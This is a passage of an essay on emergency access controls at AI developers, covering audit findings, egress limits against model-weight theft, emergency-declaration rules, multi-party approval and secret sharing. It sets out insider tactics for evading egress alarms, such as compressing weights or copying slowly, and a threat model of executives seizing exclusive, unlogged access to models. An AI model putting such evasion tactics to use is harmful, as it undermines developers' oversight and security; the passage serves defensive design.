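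The managers disputed the scale of the problem. They said that they did review the logs, and that one employee had used the emergency account to get back in after mistyping his password and locking himself out. The auditors answered that counting incidents understated the problem when the accounts were so powerful. The auditors have the better argument, since someone who resets a superuser password during an emergency session can use the new password after the session ends. The managers agreed to write formal rules for reviewing the logs.

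A more recent audit found a better result. The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (June 2026) covered 27 of the government's largest bodies. At the Department of Social Services, staff had reviewed and closed every firefighter session and kept the evidence. Some reviews missed the department's 14-day deadline, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the delays were reasonable. The department was also still writing rules for non-emergency use of the accounts, which suggests that staff use them outside emergencies.

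The same auditors found weaker reviews elsewhere. These cases concern powerful accounts in general, of which emergency accounts are one kind:

- Services Australia, which pays welfare and health benefits, reviewed alerts from its aged care system every week and month, though not consistently. Its reviewers mostly checked whether the type of action was an approved one, without asking whether the particular change was appropriate.
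- The health department recorded events in the system that manages the national medical stockpile, but nobody monitored what the powerful users did there.
- The Department of Veterans' Affairs relied on Services Australia to monitor two of its systems. Services Australia sent it a report of suspicious activity but did no monitoring on its behalf.
- The National Disability Insurance Agency could not give the auditors evidence they had asked for, because of a fault in one system's log history.

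A review that checks only the type of action would miss a theft of model weights, because the thief only needs to read a file, which is an approved type of action. At Veterans' Affairs, each organisation could think that the other was watching, much as FBI staff and telephone companies each assumed that the other had checked the exigent letters.

Auditors in the Australian state of New South Wales found that nine of 26 agencies neither restricted nor monitored their powerful accounts, according to iTnews' *NSW agencies found wanting in privileged access review*. *Putting Out Fires*, from the trade publication SAPinsider, reports that logs of emergency "firefighter" sessions can sit unchecked for weeks or months, and blames their growing volume. It also reports that up to 20 percent of what people do in these sessions isn't critical. It doesn't explain how it reached that figure, but one would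 expect a backlog where staff use emergency accounts for ordinary work.

All of these bodies knew that auditors would return. No outside auditor publishes comparable findings about how AI developers review emergency access, so there is no basis for assuming that the developers do better.

### Who must not review

Nobody should review their own emergency use. The Australian National Audit Office found in 2023–24 that some reviewers of privileged users at the climate and energy department could review themselves. The department also kept no evidence of the reviews.

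Nobody should review an action taken by someone they report to, directly or further up the chain. A reviewer is useful only if she can say that something looks wrong, and few people will say that about whoever decides their pay. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about approvals. They suggest letting staff refer a doubtful approval to a security or investigations team afterwards, or having someone independent check a share of all approvals.

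The rule is harder to apply to executives than to engineers. The central security team cannot review the head of security's use of emergency access, because the team works for her. Everyone in the company reports to the chief executive, so the board or an outside reviewer it appoints has to review the chief executive's use. A company that isn't willing to arrange this should not give its chief executive emergency access.

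If two engineers on a small team always review each other, each has a reason to be lenient. Software can avoid this by picking the reviewer at random from those who qualify, and it can use the company's staff directory to exclude anyone below the person who acted.

### Four real cases in 204 flags

When staff use emergency access too often for reviewers to check every use, companies have software flag the suspicious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff use the emergency path 10,000 times a year and that five of those uses are abusive. The software flags 80 percent of the abusive uses and 2 percent of the honest ones.

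- Real flags: 5 × 0.8 = 4
- False flags: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200

About 4 of 204 flags are real, or one in 51, even though the software correctly clears about 98 percent of honest uses. It misses the fifth abusive use. A reviewer would get about four flags a week and see a real case once every three months. After fifty innocent explanations, she is likely to accept an abuser's explanation too.

For half of the flags to be real, the software's false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. Checking tickets can achieve part of that reduction. If it cleared nine out of ten false alarms, 20 would remain beside the four real ones, and one flag in six would be real. That assumes none of the abusers cited a genuine ticket. An insider who waited for a real outage would pass the check, and their flag would be cleared along with those of honest staff.

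With 50 uses a year, the company doesn't need flags, because one person can review every use. If each review takes an hour, that is about an hour a week, a quarter of the time the 204 flags would take. If all five abusive uses were still among the 50, one use in ten would be abusive, and a reviewer who finds abuse every couple of months is more likely to stay alert. This is a strong practical reason to keep emergency use rare, mostly by giving staff better ordinary tools.

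A company could also have an AI model read all 10,000 logs, which would solve the staffing problem. But if the model wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest users, it would still send about 200 of them to a person for review.

### Stopping a copy before it finishes

Even a reviewer who judges every case correctly can't recover weights that have already been copied out. To prevent the loss, someone has to stop the copying while it is in progress, so the speed of the connection matters as much as the quality of the review.

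Copying two terabytes of model weights, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre. At 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a home broadband connection, it would take about 44 hours. The following table shows how much of the file a thief would have when someone stopped the copying.

| Time until someone stops the copying | Copied at 10 gigabits a second | Copied at 100 megabits a second |
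|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 56% | 0.6% |
| 1 hour | All of it | 2% |
| 1 day | All of it | 54% |
| 1 week | All of it | All of it |

A weekly team meeting is too late at either speed. Microsoft's instructions for emergency accounts allow an alarm that depends on an hourly search of sign-in records, but that is fast enough only at the lower speed.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave its systems. It explained that model weights are much larger than nearly everything else a company sends out, so a theft would either take a long time or show up as unusual traffic, which security systems can block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until stealing a model undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise got deep into its systems. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to work out how data leaves its systems,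 which made it better at detecting and responding to problems.

To choose a limit, a developer can start from the slowest response it expects. If it needs an hour to notice and stop a copy, and can accept losing at most 1 percent of a two-terabyte file, the limit has to be 20 gigabytes an hour, or about 44 megabits a second. Part of a model is usually useless by itself, but the thief might come back for the rest, so the tolerated share should be small.

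A thief who prepares could shrink the file by storing each number in the model less precisely. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 would cut two terabytes to half a terabyte, which takes about 11 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second, and the model would probably still work nearly as well. Limiting network speed protects smaller models less, since one of 100 gigabytes would take a little over two hours to copy. It also does nothing to stop someone who can plug in a drive.

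She could also go slowly, to stay below the traffic level that sets off the alarm. At 20 gigabytes a day, two terabytes would take 100 days. No single day would look unusual, so the software has to add up what each account and each destination has received over months. But by going slowly, she loses her main advantage over a reviewer, which is that she can finish in one session and disappear. She has to keep using her access week after week while her colleagues and the central team read the logs. This is much closer to the repeated behaviour that the hospital's emails stopped.

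All of this assumes that one person can't both open the weights and raise the egress limit. The response to the alert also has to work at night. Software can cut the connection as soon as the traffic looks wrong, without waiting for a person. A false alarm would interrupt a transfer, which an engineer can restart in the morning.

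## Who should decide that there is an emergency?

Most of the emergency paths described so far let the person who wants the access decide whether there is an emergency. A doctor in Porto picks "urgency" from a list, and an engineer at Google types a justification. FBI staff decided for themselves that their letters were exigent. Narrow permissions and expiry times still limit what these people can do, but anyone willing to lie can invoke the emergency rules at any time.

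An organisation can avoid this by having one person declare the emergency and another use the access. Governments have the longest experience with this arrangement, and nuclear plants use a faster version of it.

### Rome and the growing majority

About nine in ten modern constitutions set out who may declare an emergency and what extra powers the government then gets. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposes a new set of such rules, inspired by the Roman Republic, for terrorist attacks.

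In a crisis, the Roman Senate could propose that the two consuls, the chief executives for the year, appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so he gave up power by agreeing and had good reason to refuse unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could renew his term. He still depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years and says that none broke the six-month rule.

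The office then fell out of use for more than a century. Sulla, backed by an army, revived it in 82 BC with no time limit, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The old rules had probably worked because earlier dictators, unlike Sulla and Caesar, needed the goodwill of the people who had appointed them.

Ackerman thinks it would be odd to copy Rome and replace an experienced prime minister with a temporary dictator when things are at their worst. He would let the executive declare the emergency and act alone, but only for a week if the legislature is sitting and two weeks if it is not. After that the emergency lapses unless the legislature votes to continue it, and each extension needs more votes than the last. The right-hand column assumes a chamber of 100 members who all vote.

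| Period | Support needed | Opponents who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First one or two weeks | None | Nobody |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Each later extension | 80% | 21 |

After about seven months, a fifth of the chamber plus one member can end the emergency. Ackerman expects the rule to affect behaviour before then, because a president who knows he will need those votes has a reason to use his powers with restraint. The rule also makes opposition easier, since a legislator who voted for the emergency in the first week, when refusing would have looked reckless, can say two months later that she has supported it long enough.

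An expiry date achieves little if the person who holds the power can renew it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency and can also extend it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than 45 years. Israel's parliament has to renew the country's state of emergency at least once a year, but a simple majority is enough. When Ackerman wrote, that emergency had lasted since the country's founding.

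The main objection to all such checks is that they fail when people are frightened. Ackerman partly agrees, writing that no legal structure will prevent a disaster for civil liberties if attacks come too often, and that his plan makes most sense where attacks are rare. He also expects officials to hide their mistakes, and thinks that having to win ever larger majorities would tempt them further. He would therefore give the political minority some control over information.

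Two other legal scholars, Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, drew a more drastic conclusion from the same worry. In Ackerman's summary, they suggest that officials in a crisis might do better to break the law openly and then ask the public to ratify what they did, so that the law itself stays intact. Ackerman replies that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may keep doing it. In a company, the equivalent would be an engineer who breaks the two-person rule and admits it the next morning. This approach suits rules that are only written down. If software enforces the rule, she can't break it unless someone has built a way to do so. The approach also relies on people admitting what they did, which a thief would not do.

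Some evidence suggests that checks on the executive hold better than pessimists expect. *The Bound Executive* (2021), an article in a journal of constitutional law, used countries' responses to the 2020 pandemic to test the common claim that only the executive can act in a crisis. In many countries, courts, legislatures and regional governments constrained the national executive. However, a pandemic lasts for months, which gives courts time to hear cases.

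That difference in speed restricts what an AI developer can take from constitutions. Ackerman's votes limit how long someone can hold emergency powers, but a thief with fast access to model weights may need only half an hour. The Roman rule against appointing oneself is more useful here because it applies before the access is first used.

### In the control room

A US nuclear plant runs under a licence with detailed technical specifications, and its operators sometimes have only minutes to act. Section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations lets a plant depart from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no action within the licence that would give adequate protection is immediately apparent. Section 50.54(y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the action before anyone takes it. A reporting rule in the eCFR then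 requires the plant to tell the regulator as soon as practical, and always within one hour.

The condition about alternatives is the part most worth copying, because a reviewer can usually establish whether a permitted action would have been enough. Whether an incident was an emergency can be argued about for weeks. Suppose that a model's weights are damaged and an engineer wants to copy a good version by hand. If software could fetch the copy from another site, her request fails the condition, however serious the outage is.

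The regulation does not require the senior operator who approves a departure to be a different person from the one who carries it out, and the approver does not always need a licence. In 2004 the NRC approved an industry template for security plans under which the plant's top emergency official would get a licensed senior operator's approval before departing from the licence. Some people in the industry asked whether the regulation required this. The NRC answered in draft guidance in 2008 that it did not. When more senior staff are available, the decision passes up the chain of command to them, and they need neither a licence nor the agreement of anyone who has one. The agency issued the guidance on 29 October, according to NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2008).

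This gives the plant one clear decision-maker, which matters when there is little time, but it also lets the person with the most authority overrule the person who best understands the reactor. The NRC allows each plant to choose whether to adopt the stricter template, which provides two judgements instead of one.

The same regulation also lets a plant depart from its licence to meet national security objectives, but the plant can't decide for itself that a national security emergency exists. Only Congress, by passing a law, or the president, by issuing an order, can establish one. The plant receives the objectives through the NRC.

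It makes sense to treat the two cases differently. Operators can read a falling water level on their instruments, and investigators can check the records later. An operator also gains nothing personally from inventing a cooling fault. A claim about national security rests on facts that nobody in the control room can check, and the plant's owner might profit from it. The NRC has kept both arrangements in a newer set of licensing rules. In the version current in July 2026, eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* repeats the two conditions and the approval in almost the same words, and a neighbouring section leaves the declaration of a national security emergency to Congress or the president.

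Some emergencies at an AI developer are visible to everyone, while others may be known at first to only one person. Anyone can see that a chatbot is insulting millions of users. But a warning that a foreign intelligence service is about to steal the model may come in one phone call to one executive, and that kind of emergency would justify moving the model's weights quickly.

### Emergency clauses in AI companies' safety policies

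Large AI developers publish policies that commit them to certain safeguards as their models become more dangerous, and some have included exceptions for urgent situations. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, covered two kinds of emergency. In a "safety emergency", a model already on sale turns out to be more dangerous than the company's tests had shown. In an "extreme emergency", the danger comes from someone else, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 had a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly.

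Both companies have since written exceptions that depend on what a competitor does. The table sets out who could use each clause.

| Clause | What it allows | Who invokes it | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: safety emergency | Halting sales to new customers and adding safeguards for existing ones | Anthropic | Affected customers |
| Anthropic, 2023: extreme emergency | Loosening its own restrictions substantially, if AI would help in defence | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | The public, as far as possible |
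| OpenAI, 2023: fast track | Urgent review of a new risk | The chair of its internal Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership |
| Anthropic, 2024: competitor without safeguards | Lowering its required safeguards | Anthropic | The US government, which it would urge to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025: competitor without safeguards | Adjusting its requirements | OpenAI | The public |

OpenAI's fast track carries little risk of abuse because it only makes a review happen sooner. Anthropic's safety emergency also carries little risk because it adds restrictions, so a false declaration would cost the company some sales. In a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong, a critic quoted the passage on safety emergencies and thought the text that replaced it in 2024 was slightly worse. The older version also called for a detailed post-mortem after any such emergency.

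The clauses that loosen safeguards are the ones that need an independent party to declare the emergency, but in all three the company decides whether the condition holds. The company would also benefit from declaring one, since weaker safeguards cost less and let it release models sooner. Anthropic's 2023 clause had the strongest check. It applied only to an imminent global catastrophe, and the company could act only in consultation with governments. The 2024 clause requires a rival who poses a serious risk to the world, and it has the company argue to the government for regulation. A government could object under either version, but under the 2023 clause it would have heard about the change beforehand.

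Anthropic's ordinary procedure was stricter than this in one respect. Under its October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided together whether a model was safe enough to release (Anthropic, 2024). If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. It would be strange for an emergency decision to involve fewer people than a routine release when the company has hours to spare.

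The version in force since July 2026 covers temporary departures through the reporting rule described earlier. No one has to declare an emergency, and outsiders may not learn of a departure for months, whereas the NRC gives a nuclear plant one hour to report one.

These clauses mainly concern which safeguards a model needs. They don't specify who could suspend the two-person rule on model weights at night, though the need for that decision is far more likely to arise than a situation in which a rogue state is on the brink of catastrophe.

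### When the boss says it is urgent

Having one person declare an emergency and another use the emergency access only helps if the first person can refuse, even when the person asking is senior to her. Barrett and colleagues advise organisations to make sure, before building an approval system, that both the software and the social setting allow a refusal. They think the system has little value otherwise.

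An emergency makes refusing harder. The approver has no time to check the story, and if it is true, she will be the person who kept the service down. A simple comparison shows how this works. Approving is the safer choice for her if

p × R > (1 − p) × q × A

where:

- p is the chance that the emergency is real
- R is what it costs her to have refused a real one
- q is the chance that anyone discovers a false one
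- A is what it costs her to have approved a false one

As an invented example, suppose that a request has only a 20 percent chance of being genuine, that R and A are both 10, and that one false emergency in ten comes to light. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from refusing and 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 from approving. She therefore approves, though she thinks the story is probably a lie.

Barrett and colleagues suggest independent audits, which work by raising q. If auditors would catch half of the false emergencies, her expected loss from approving is 4, and she refuses. She breaks even if they would catch one in four. But if the person asking decides her pay, so that R is 40, her expected loss from refusing is 8. Approving matches that only if the auditors catch every false emergency, which no audit does. For requests from her own managers, the better remedy is to give the decision to someone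 they don't manage.

Their other suggestion, a referral to a security team afterwards, is realistic because someone who can't bring herself to say no to a director may still send a message once he has left the room. That is soon enough for a bad configuration change but not for weights, where she needs to be able to pass the decision to the security team before it takes effect, without having to say that she is refusing.

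Narrow requests also help. Barrett and colleagues point out that an approver can be much more confident about what she is authorising when she sees one specific command than when she is asked to grant broad access. A director who can talk someone into approving "I need to get in and fix this" will find it harder to explain why the fix involves copying a file to a laptop.

Ackerman's point about legislators also applies to approvers. Someone who has already said yes can refuse an extension without seeming obstructive, and by then she knows more about the emergency. Organisations should therefore expect most refusals to come at the first renewal, and schedule that renewal early.

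### Leaders with exclusive access

Pressure from a manager is a problem even if the manager means well. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about leaders who do not. It argues that AI could let a small group seize power, because sufficiently capable systems could replace the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation has always been needed. One risk factor it describes is exclusive access, in which the heads of a company or government can use capabilities that nobody else has.

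Declaring an emergency would be a convenient way to get exclusive access to a model. A chief executive could announce that spies have penetrated the company, and that until further notice only he and three colleagues may use the newest model. He could say they will turn off its logging because the spies may be reading the logs. Each step would sound like a security measure. He wouldn't need to copy the weights, because running the model without filters or records would be enough. Employees who doubted the story would have no way to check it.

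Nobody knows how likely this is at any particular company, and the argument holds only if AI systems can do the work of very many people. The leader need not have planned anything, because someone who took sole control for good reasons may find other reasons to keep it, which was Ackerman's concern about governments.

The usual reply is that a company needs somebody who can act fast. On a Friday in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and somebody had to decide that evening what the order meant. A committee that needed until Monday would have been too late. An executive may also be the only person with the relevant facts, for example after a warning from an intelligence agency.

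This is a good argument for letting an executive stop things. In the publicly known urgent cases at AI developers, including the July 2025 episode with Grok, the developer needed to quickly withdraw a model or restore an older one. No leader needed to gain access to anything. So a chief executive could keep the power to order a shutdown alone, at any hour, and still need someone else to declare an emergency before anyone removes a safeguard.

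A secret warning is a harder case, because the person who must declare the emergency can't verify it and will be inclined to defer to the executive who reports it. It helps to make the executive write down what he was told, by whom and when, in a record that goes to a board member the same hour. One phone call to the agency named in the record could then expose a lie.

### Declaring, notifying, renewing

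A developer could combine these ideas as follows. All the figures are illustrative.

**Someone other than the person using emergency access should declare the emergency.** The declarer should not report to that person or gain anything from the declaration. The exception is an action that only lowers risk, such as stopping a model, where the person on the spot can both declare the emergency and act.

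People who can declare an emergency are easier to find than approvers because they don't have to understand the action. They only have to confirm that a condition written down beforehand is true, such as that the payment service has been returning errors for ten minutes. Customer support staff or an outside monitoring firm could do that. If ten people can declare and each independently has an 80 percent chance of answering, the chance that none does is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Some of them should use a different network, in case the outage takes down their phones.

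A monitoring system could also declare the emergency automatically, but an insider might then cause an outage to open the emergency path. A human would probably declare an emergency too, because the outage would be real. The remedy is to tie each kind of emergency to a short list of actions, much as the hospital framework described earlier ties low blood oxygen to certain records. A failure of the chat service would then let an engineer restart servers but not access stored weights.

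**Someone outside the user's chain of command should be notified immediately.** Software should send the notice, because a person might forget or deliberately not send it. The notice should name the user and whoever declared the emergency, and state which permitted action was inadequate, following the nuclear rule. An on-call member of the security team can receive notices about engineers, but notices about the head of security or the chief executive should go to the board or its outside reviewer. The recipient also needs a way to cut off the access, so that she can stop misuse while it is happening.

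**The access ends unless other people renew it.** A panel of five people who aren't using the access could decide on renewals and, following Ackerman, require more votes each time. People become easier to reach as an emergency goes on, so the growing quorum need not cut off an honest engineer in the middle of a repair, even though four people are harder to reach than two.

| Time since the declaration | Votes needed out of five | Chance that each member answers | Chance that the renewal stalls |
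|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 80% | 0.7% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 24 hours | 4 | 99% | 0.1% |

If the rule required four votes after the first hour, the renewal would stall 26 percent of the time. Requiring few votes at first and more later therefore makes the repair less likely to be interrupted when it is most urgent, and lets two doubters end an emergency that has lasted a day. When access lapses, the changes already made should stay in place so that the service doesn't fail again.

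In a company, the panel is the weakest part of this design, because its members may well work for the chief executive, whereas a legislature doesn't work for the president. The chief executive could replace members who doubt the emergency on its second day. The developer can make that harder by requiring the board to approve changes to the panel and delaying them for a week, so that whoever was on the panel when the emergency began is still on it for the vote.

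## Can the emergency path itself require two people, or be removed?

A separate person who declares the emergency and a panel that decides on renewals limit when an engineer may use emergency access, but she still acts alone once she is in. Some organisations accept this, some require a second person even in an emergency, and a few have built systems that nobody can log in to.

One person acting alone can use Microsoft's permanent emergency accounts or Google's override for unreviewed code. The argument for allowing this is that a long outage is worse than a rare abuse, and that alerts and later review will catch the abuser. For its most security-critical services, however, Google requires an engineer to get a colleague's approval even in an emergency. Apple runs a cloud AI service with no way for its staff to get into the systems, however bad the outage.

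### Skipping the code review but keeping the colleague

An engineer at a company like Google normally changes a live service by writing the change as code. A colleague reviews it, and automation installs it in stages. In an outage, this process can take too long, and the tools it depends on may also be down.

Barrett and colleagues suggest broad multi-party authorization as a break-glass mechanism for unusual actions that have no ready-made procedure. An engineer asks to join a group with access to live systems, or to act under a particular role, and one colleague must approve. She then makes the repair directly, without going through the code repository or having the change reviewed.

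A colleague can approve emergency access quickly because it only takes knowing that the service is down and that the engineer is on call, whereas reviewing code means understanding it. But the approver can't know what the engineer will type once she has access. An insider could wait for a real outage, get an honest approval, and then copy files.

Google reduces this risk with programs it calls safe proxies, which run an engineer's commands for her if their rules allow it. She doesn't need approval to check how much of a machine's capacity a service is using, but a colleague must approve before she deletes data or shuts a service down. If something fails unexpectedly, she can still run a command outside the usual playbook if a colleague approves it.

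Google's rule on shutdowns is stricter than the principle that one person may stop a service, probably because the services do different things. Shutting down a database harms everyone who depends on it, while a misbehaving AI model does harm for as long as it runs.

Emergency grants for Google's most critical services are so rare that a security team audits each one. Google's description, last updated in June 2024, doesn't include figures for how long engineers wait for approval. Google's example shows that a very large company can run a two-person emergency path, but a start-up may not have staff awake in several time zones, as Google does.

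Barrett and colleagues recommend building the approval check into a shared library, so that a team can require a second person to approve an action by changing one configuration setting. Someone could remove the requirement just as easily, so changing that setting should also take two people.

### Emergency accounts with no permissions

Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, object to emergency accounts that permanently hold powerful permissions. They would give the account no permissions of its own. Whoever signs in with it could only request temporary access, which several authorised people would have to approve. The software would then grant the permissions for a short, fixed period and immediately alert the security team.

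A thief who took this credential from a safe could only use it to request access, which would give him away, whereas a thief who took the credential for one of Microsoft's permanent accounts would immediately be an administrator.

The paper's evidence is thin. It contains no measurements, and its authors work for or advise AlienGiraffe AI, so they are not neutral about the approach. Their main example is a breach of Microsoft in which the attacker got in through an old, neglected test account that had accumulated elevated privileges. Bistolfi and colleagues call this exactly the type of access that emergency accounts have, but nobody had set up the account for emergencies. The breach is a good argument against leaving powerful accounts unattended, but weaker evidence that an organisation can do without emergency accounts.

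The larger gap is that the design works only in emergencies where the approval system is still running. If the software that grants permissions is down, an account that has no permissions is useless. Microsoft's permanent accounts exist for that kind of lockout.

### Will anyone answer within five minutes?

Two-person emergency access depends on finding the second person. If each colleague answers within five minutes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n colleagues answers is

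1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.6, a single approver answers 60 percent of the time, but at least one in a pool of six almost always answers. The last column of the table shows the chance that an insider with a false story gets approval. It assumes that the insider has a 5 percent chance of convincing any one approver and can ask everyone in the pool until someone agrees.

| Approvers in the pool | At least one answers | At least two answer | Insider convinces at least one |
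|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | – | 5% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 64.8% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 95.9% | 26.5% |
| 12 | 99.998% | 99.97% | 46.0% |

Expanding the pool from six approvers to twelve hardly helps an honest engineer who needs one approval, but it gives the insider nearly an even chance of getting one. Software can remove most of his advantage by making the first refusal final and reporting it to the security team. He then has to convince whoever answers first, and a larger pool gives him no extra attempts. An accomplice in the pool could still answer before anyone else, so the software should pick approvers at random and move on only when one doesn't reply. This could delay an honest engineer by a few minutes.

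These figures also leave out the shared outages described earlier. Suppose one emergency in twenty cuts off every approver at once. The chance of reaching someone from a pool of six is then 0.95 × 99.6 percent, or 94.6 percent, and no pool can do better than 95 percent. A second means of contact helps far more than extra people. If a separate phone network or radio worked in nine out of ten of these outages, the chance for the pool of six would rise to 99.1 percent.

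Barrett and colleagues also point out that approvers usually all work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several, and then both make a request and approve it. For very risky operations, they suggest that the requester also confirm on a hardened phone. This stops an intruder who controls the computers, but not a dishonest employee, who will confirm on her own phone, so the developer still needs a second person to approve.

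### Cloudflare locks itself out

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two big outages in late 2025. On 18 November its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it stopped serving 28 percent of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Each began when Cloudflare sent a configuration change to data centres in hundreds of cities at once.

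Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks after the second outage, reports that the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed and that circular dependencies slowed the repairs. One of these dependencies also affected customers. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots. Turnstile was down in November, so many customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings to get around the outage.

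Cloudflare promised that by the end of March 2026 it would release configuration changes gradually, make its software fail more safely, and revise its break-glass procedures. On 20 February, while this work was under way, it had another outage when a change withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers could revert it (Cloudflare, 2026).

Cloudflare had finished this work by May. According to its *Code Orange* update, only a handful of people could use the old emergency paths, which offered limited tools. The company worked out which tools engineers need in an outage and built backup authorization for 18 key services. After exercises in small teams, it held a drill on 7 April with more than 200 staff.

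Cloudflare has apparently had no global outage since, so it has mostly used the new paths in drills. According to outages.live's *Cloudflare Access Issue* (2026), a faulty release of the company's login product on 19 November could stop some programs from authenticating, and Cloudflare reverted it. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own login products, so a worse fault of this kind could lock out its engineers too, which is the problem the new paths are meant to solve.

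These changes conflict with Barrett and colleagues' advice to restrict emergency access to very few people. Cloudflare found that its group was too small and its tools too weak. Cloudflare doesn't say whether the backup paths need a second approver, which matters more now that more people can use them. An AI developer could follow Cloudflare's approach for the systems that route users' requests, but keep a small group and a firm two-person rule for anything that can reach the model weights.

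The gradual releases may be more useful than the backup paths, because nobody needs emergency access for a repair the software has already made. Cloudflare's software now monitors each configuration change as it spreads and reverses it automatically if the service gets worse. If a server receives a configuration file it can't read, it keeps using the old one.

### Splitting a key so that no one holds it

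When the approval software is down, a second person's approval has to work without it. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this that splits a secret, such as an encryption key, into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it, while k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

Take a secret of 7 that any two of three holders should be able to rebuild. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

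y = 7 + 3x.

Each holder gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Together, the first and third holders can work out the slope as (16 − 10) ÷ (3 − 1) = 3, and then the secret as 10 − 3 = 7. The first holder alone knows one point, and lines of every slope pass through it, so the secret could be anything. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with a single share. To require three holders, they use a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

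Google's offline keys for lockouts, the one exception to its two-person rule, could use this method. Two engineers could combine their shares on a device without an approval system, chat service or company network.

Splitting a key has its own weaknesses. The device that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, so it should be a hardware security module. Combining shares doesn't itself create a record, so two dishonest holders could do it on a laptop without setting off an alarm. When employees who hold shares leave, the company has to change the key itself, because issuing new shares of the same key doesn't cancel the old ones, and two former employees who kept theirs could still rebuild it.

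### When too few people hold the key

Each extra person required for emergency access is another person whose absence can block it permanently. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, could not read the result of its leadership election. Decrypting the tally took separate keys held by three trustees, so that no two of them could collude, and one trustee permanently lost his key. The association had to hold the vote again and changed the rule so that two of the three keys would be enough.

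Its members could vote again, but an AI developer that lost the only key to its encrypted weights would have to retrain the model.

Relying on a single key holder creates a different kind of risk. QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, announced in early 2019 that its founder, Gerald Cotten, had died and that nobody else could open the offline wallets where it kept most of its customers' digital money. Investigators found that the wallets they could trace were almost empty, and Ontario's securities regulator concluded in 2020 that most of the losses came from Cotten's fraud. Because only he could open the wallets, nobody could check them while he was alive.

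The choice of k and n determines whether loss or theft is the greater danger. In this invented example, each share has a 10 percent chance of being lost over its lifetime and, separately, a 10 percent chance of being stolen.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Three holders, any one is enough | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three holders, all three needed | 27.1% | 0.1% |
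| Three holders, any two needed | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Five holders, any three needed | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The third row shows the association's old rule, which protects best against collusion and worst against carelessness. Three out of five does better than two out of three on both counts, but it requires finding a third person in an emergency. This is a small drawback for weights, which people rarely need to decrypt in a hurry. The figures assume independent losses, so the five holders shouldn't keep their shares in the same building or all belong to a team that might leave together. They should also rebuild a test key from time to time, because a lost share goes unnoticed until someone asks for it.

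### Systems that nobody can log in to

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published when the service launched in 2024, argues directly against break-glass access. During a serious outage, administrators at a cloud company can generally open a command line on live servers. The company may carefully control who gets in, but Apple considers it exceptionally difficult to limit what they do once inside. An administrator backing up a failing server could accidentally copy users' data, and criminals try to steal administrators' logins to get this access.

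Apple therefore left out the emergency path. The servers have no remote command line or debugging tools. They run only software that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add more while the server is running. Apple's reliability engineers can't bypass the privacy protections even to end an outage.

Apple's engineers get only a small set of measurements and log entries, which Apple defined and reviewed in advance. They can presumably also restart a server, which makes any stored data unreadable because each restart creates new encryption keys. For anything else, they would have to correct the software and release a new signed version. Users' devices send requests only to servers running software that Apple has entered in a public log, so Apple can't quietly install a special version for an emergency.

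Removing the emergency path mainly takes away the ability to examine a fault where it occurs. No operator can log in to the Nitro servers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. AWS acknowledges that in rare cases its staff can't track down a subtle fault on the live machine, and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. It considers this tradeoff worthwhile, but says it has to test more thoroughly before release. The loss may be greater for AI services. Faults like the three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 would be even harder to trace if engineers had only a list of measurements chosen beforehand.

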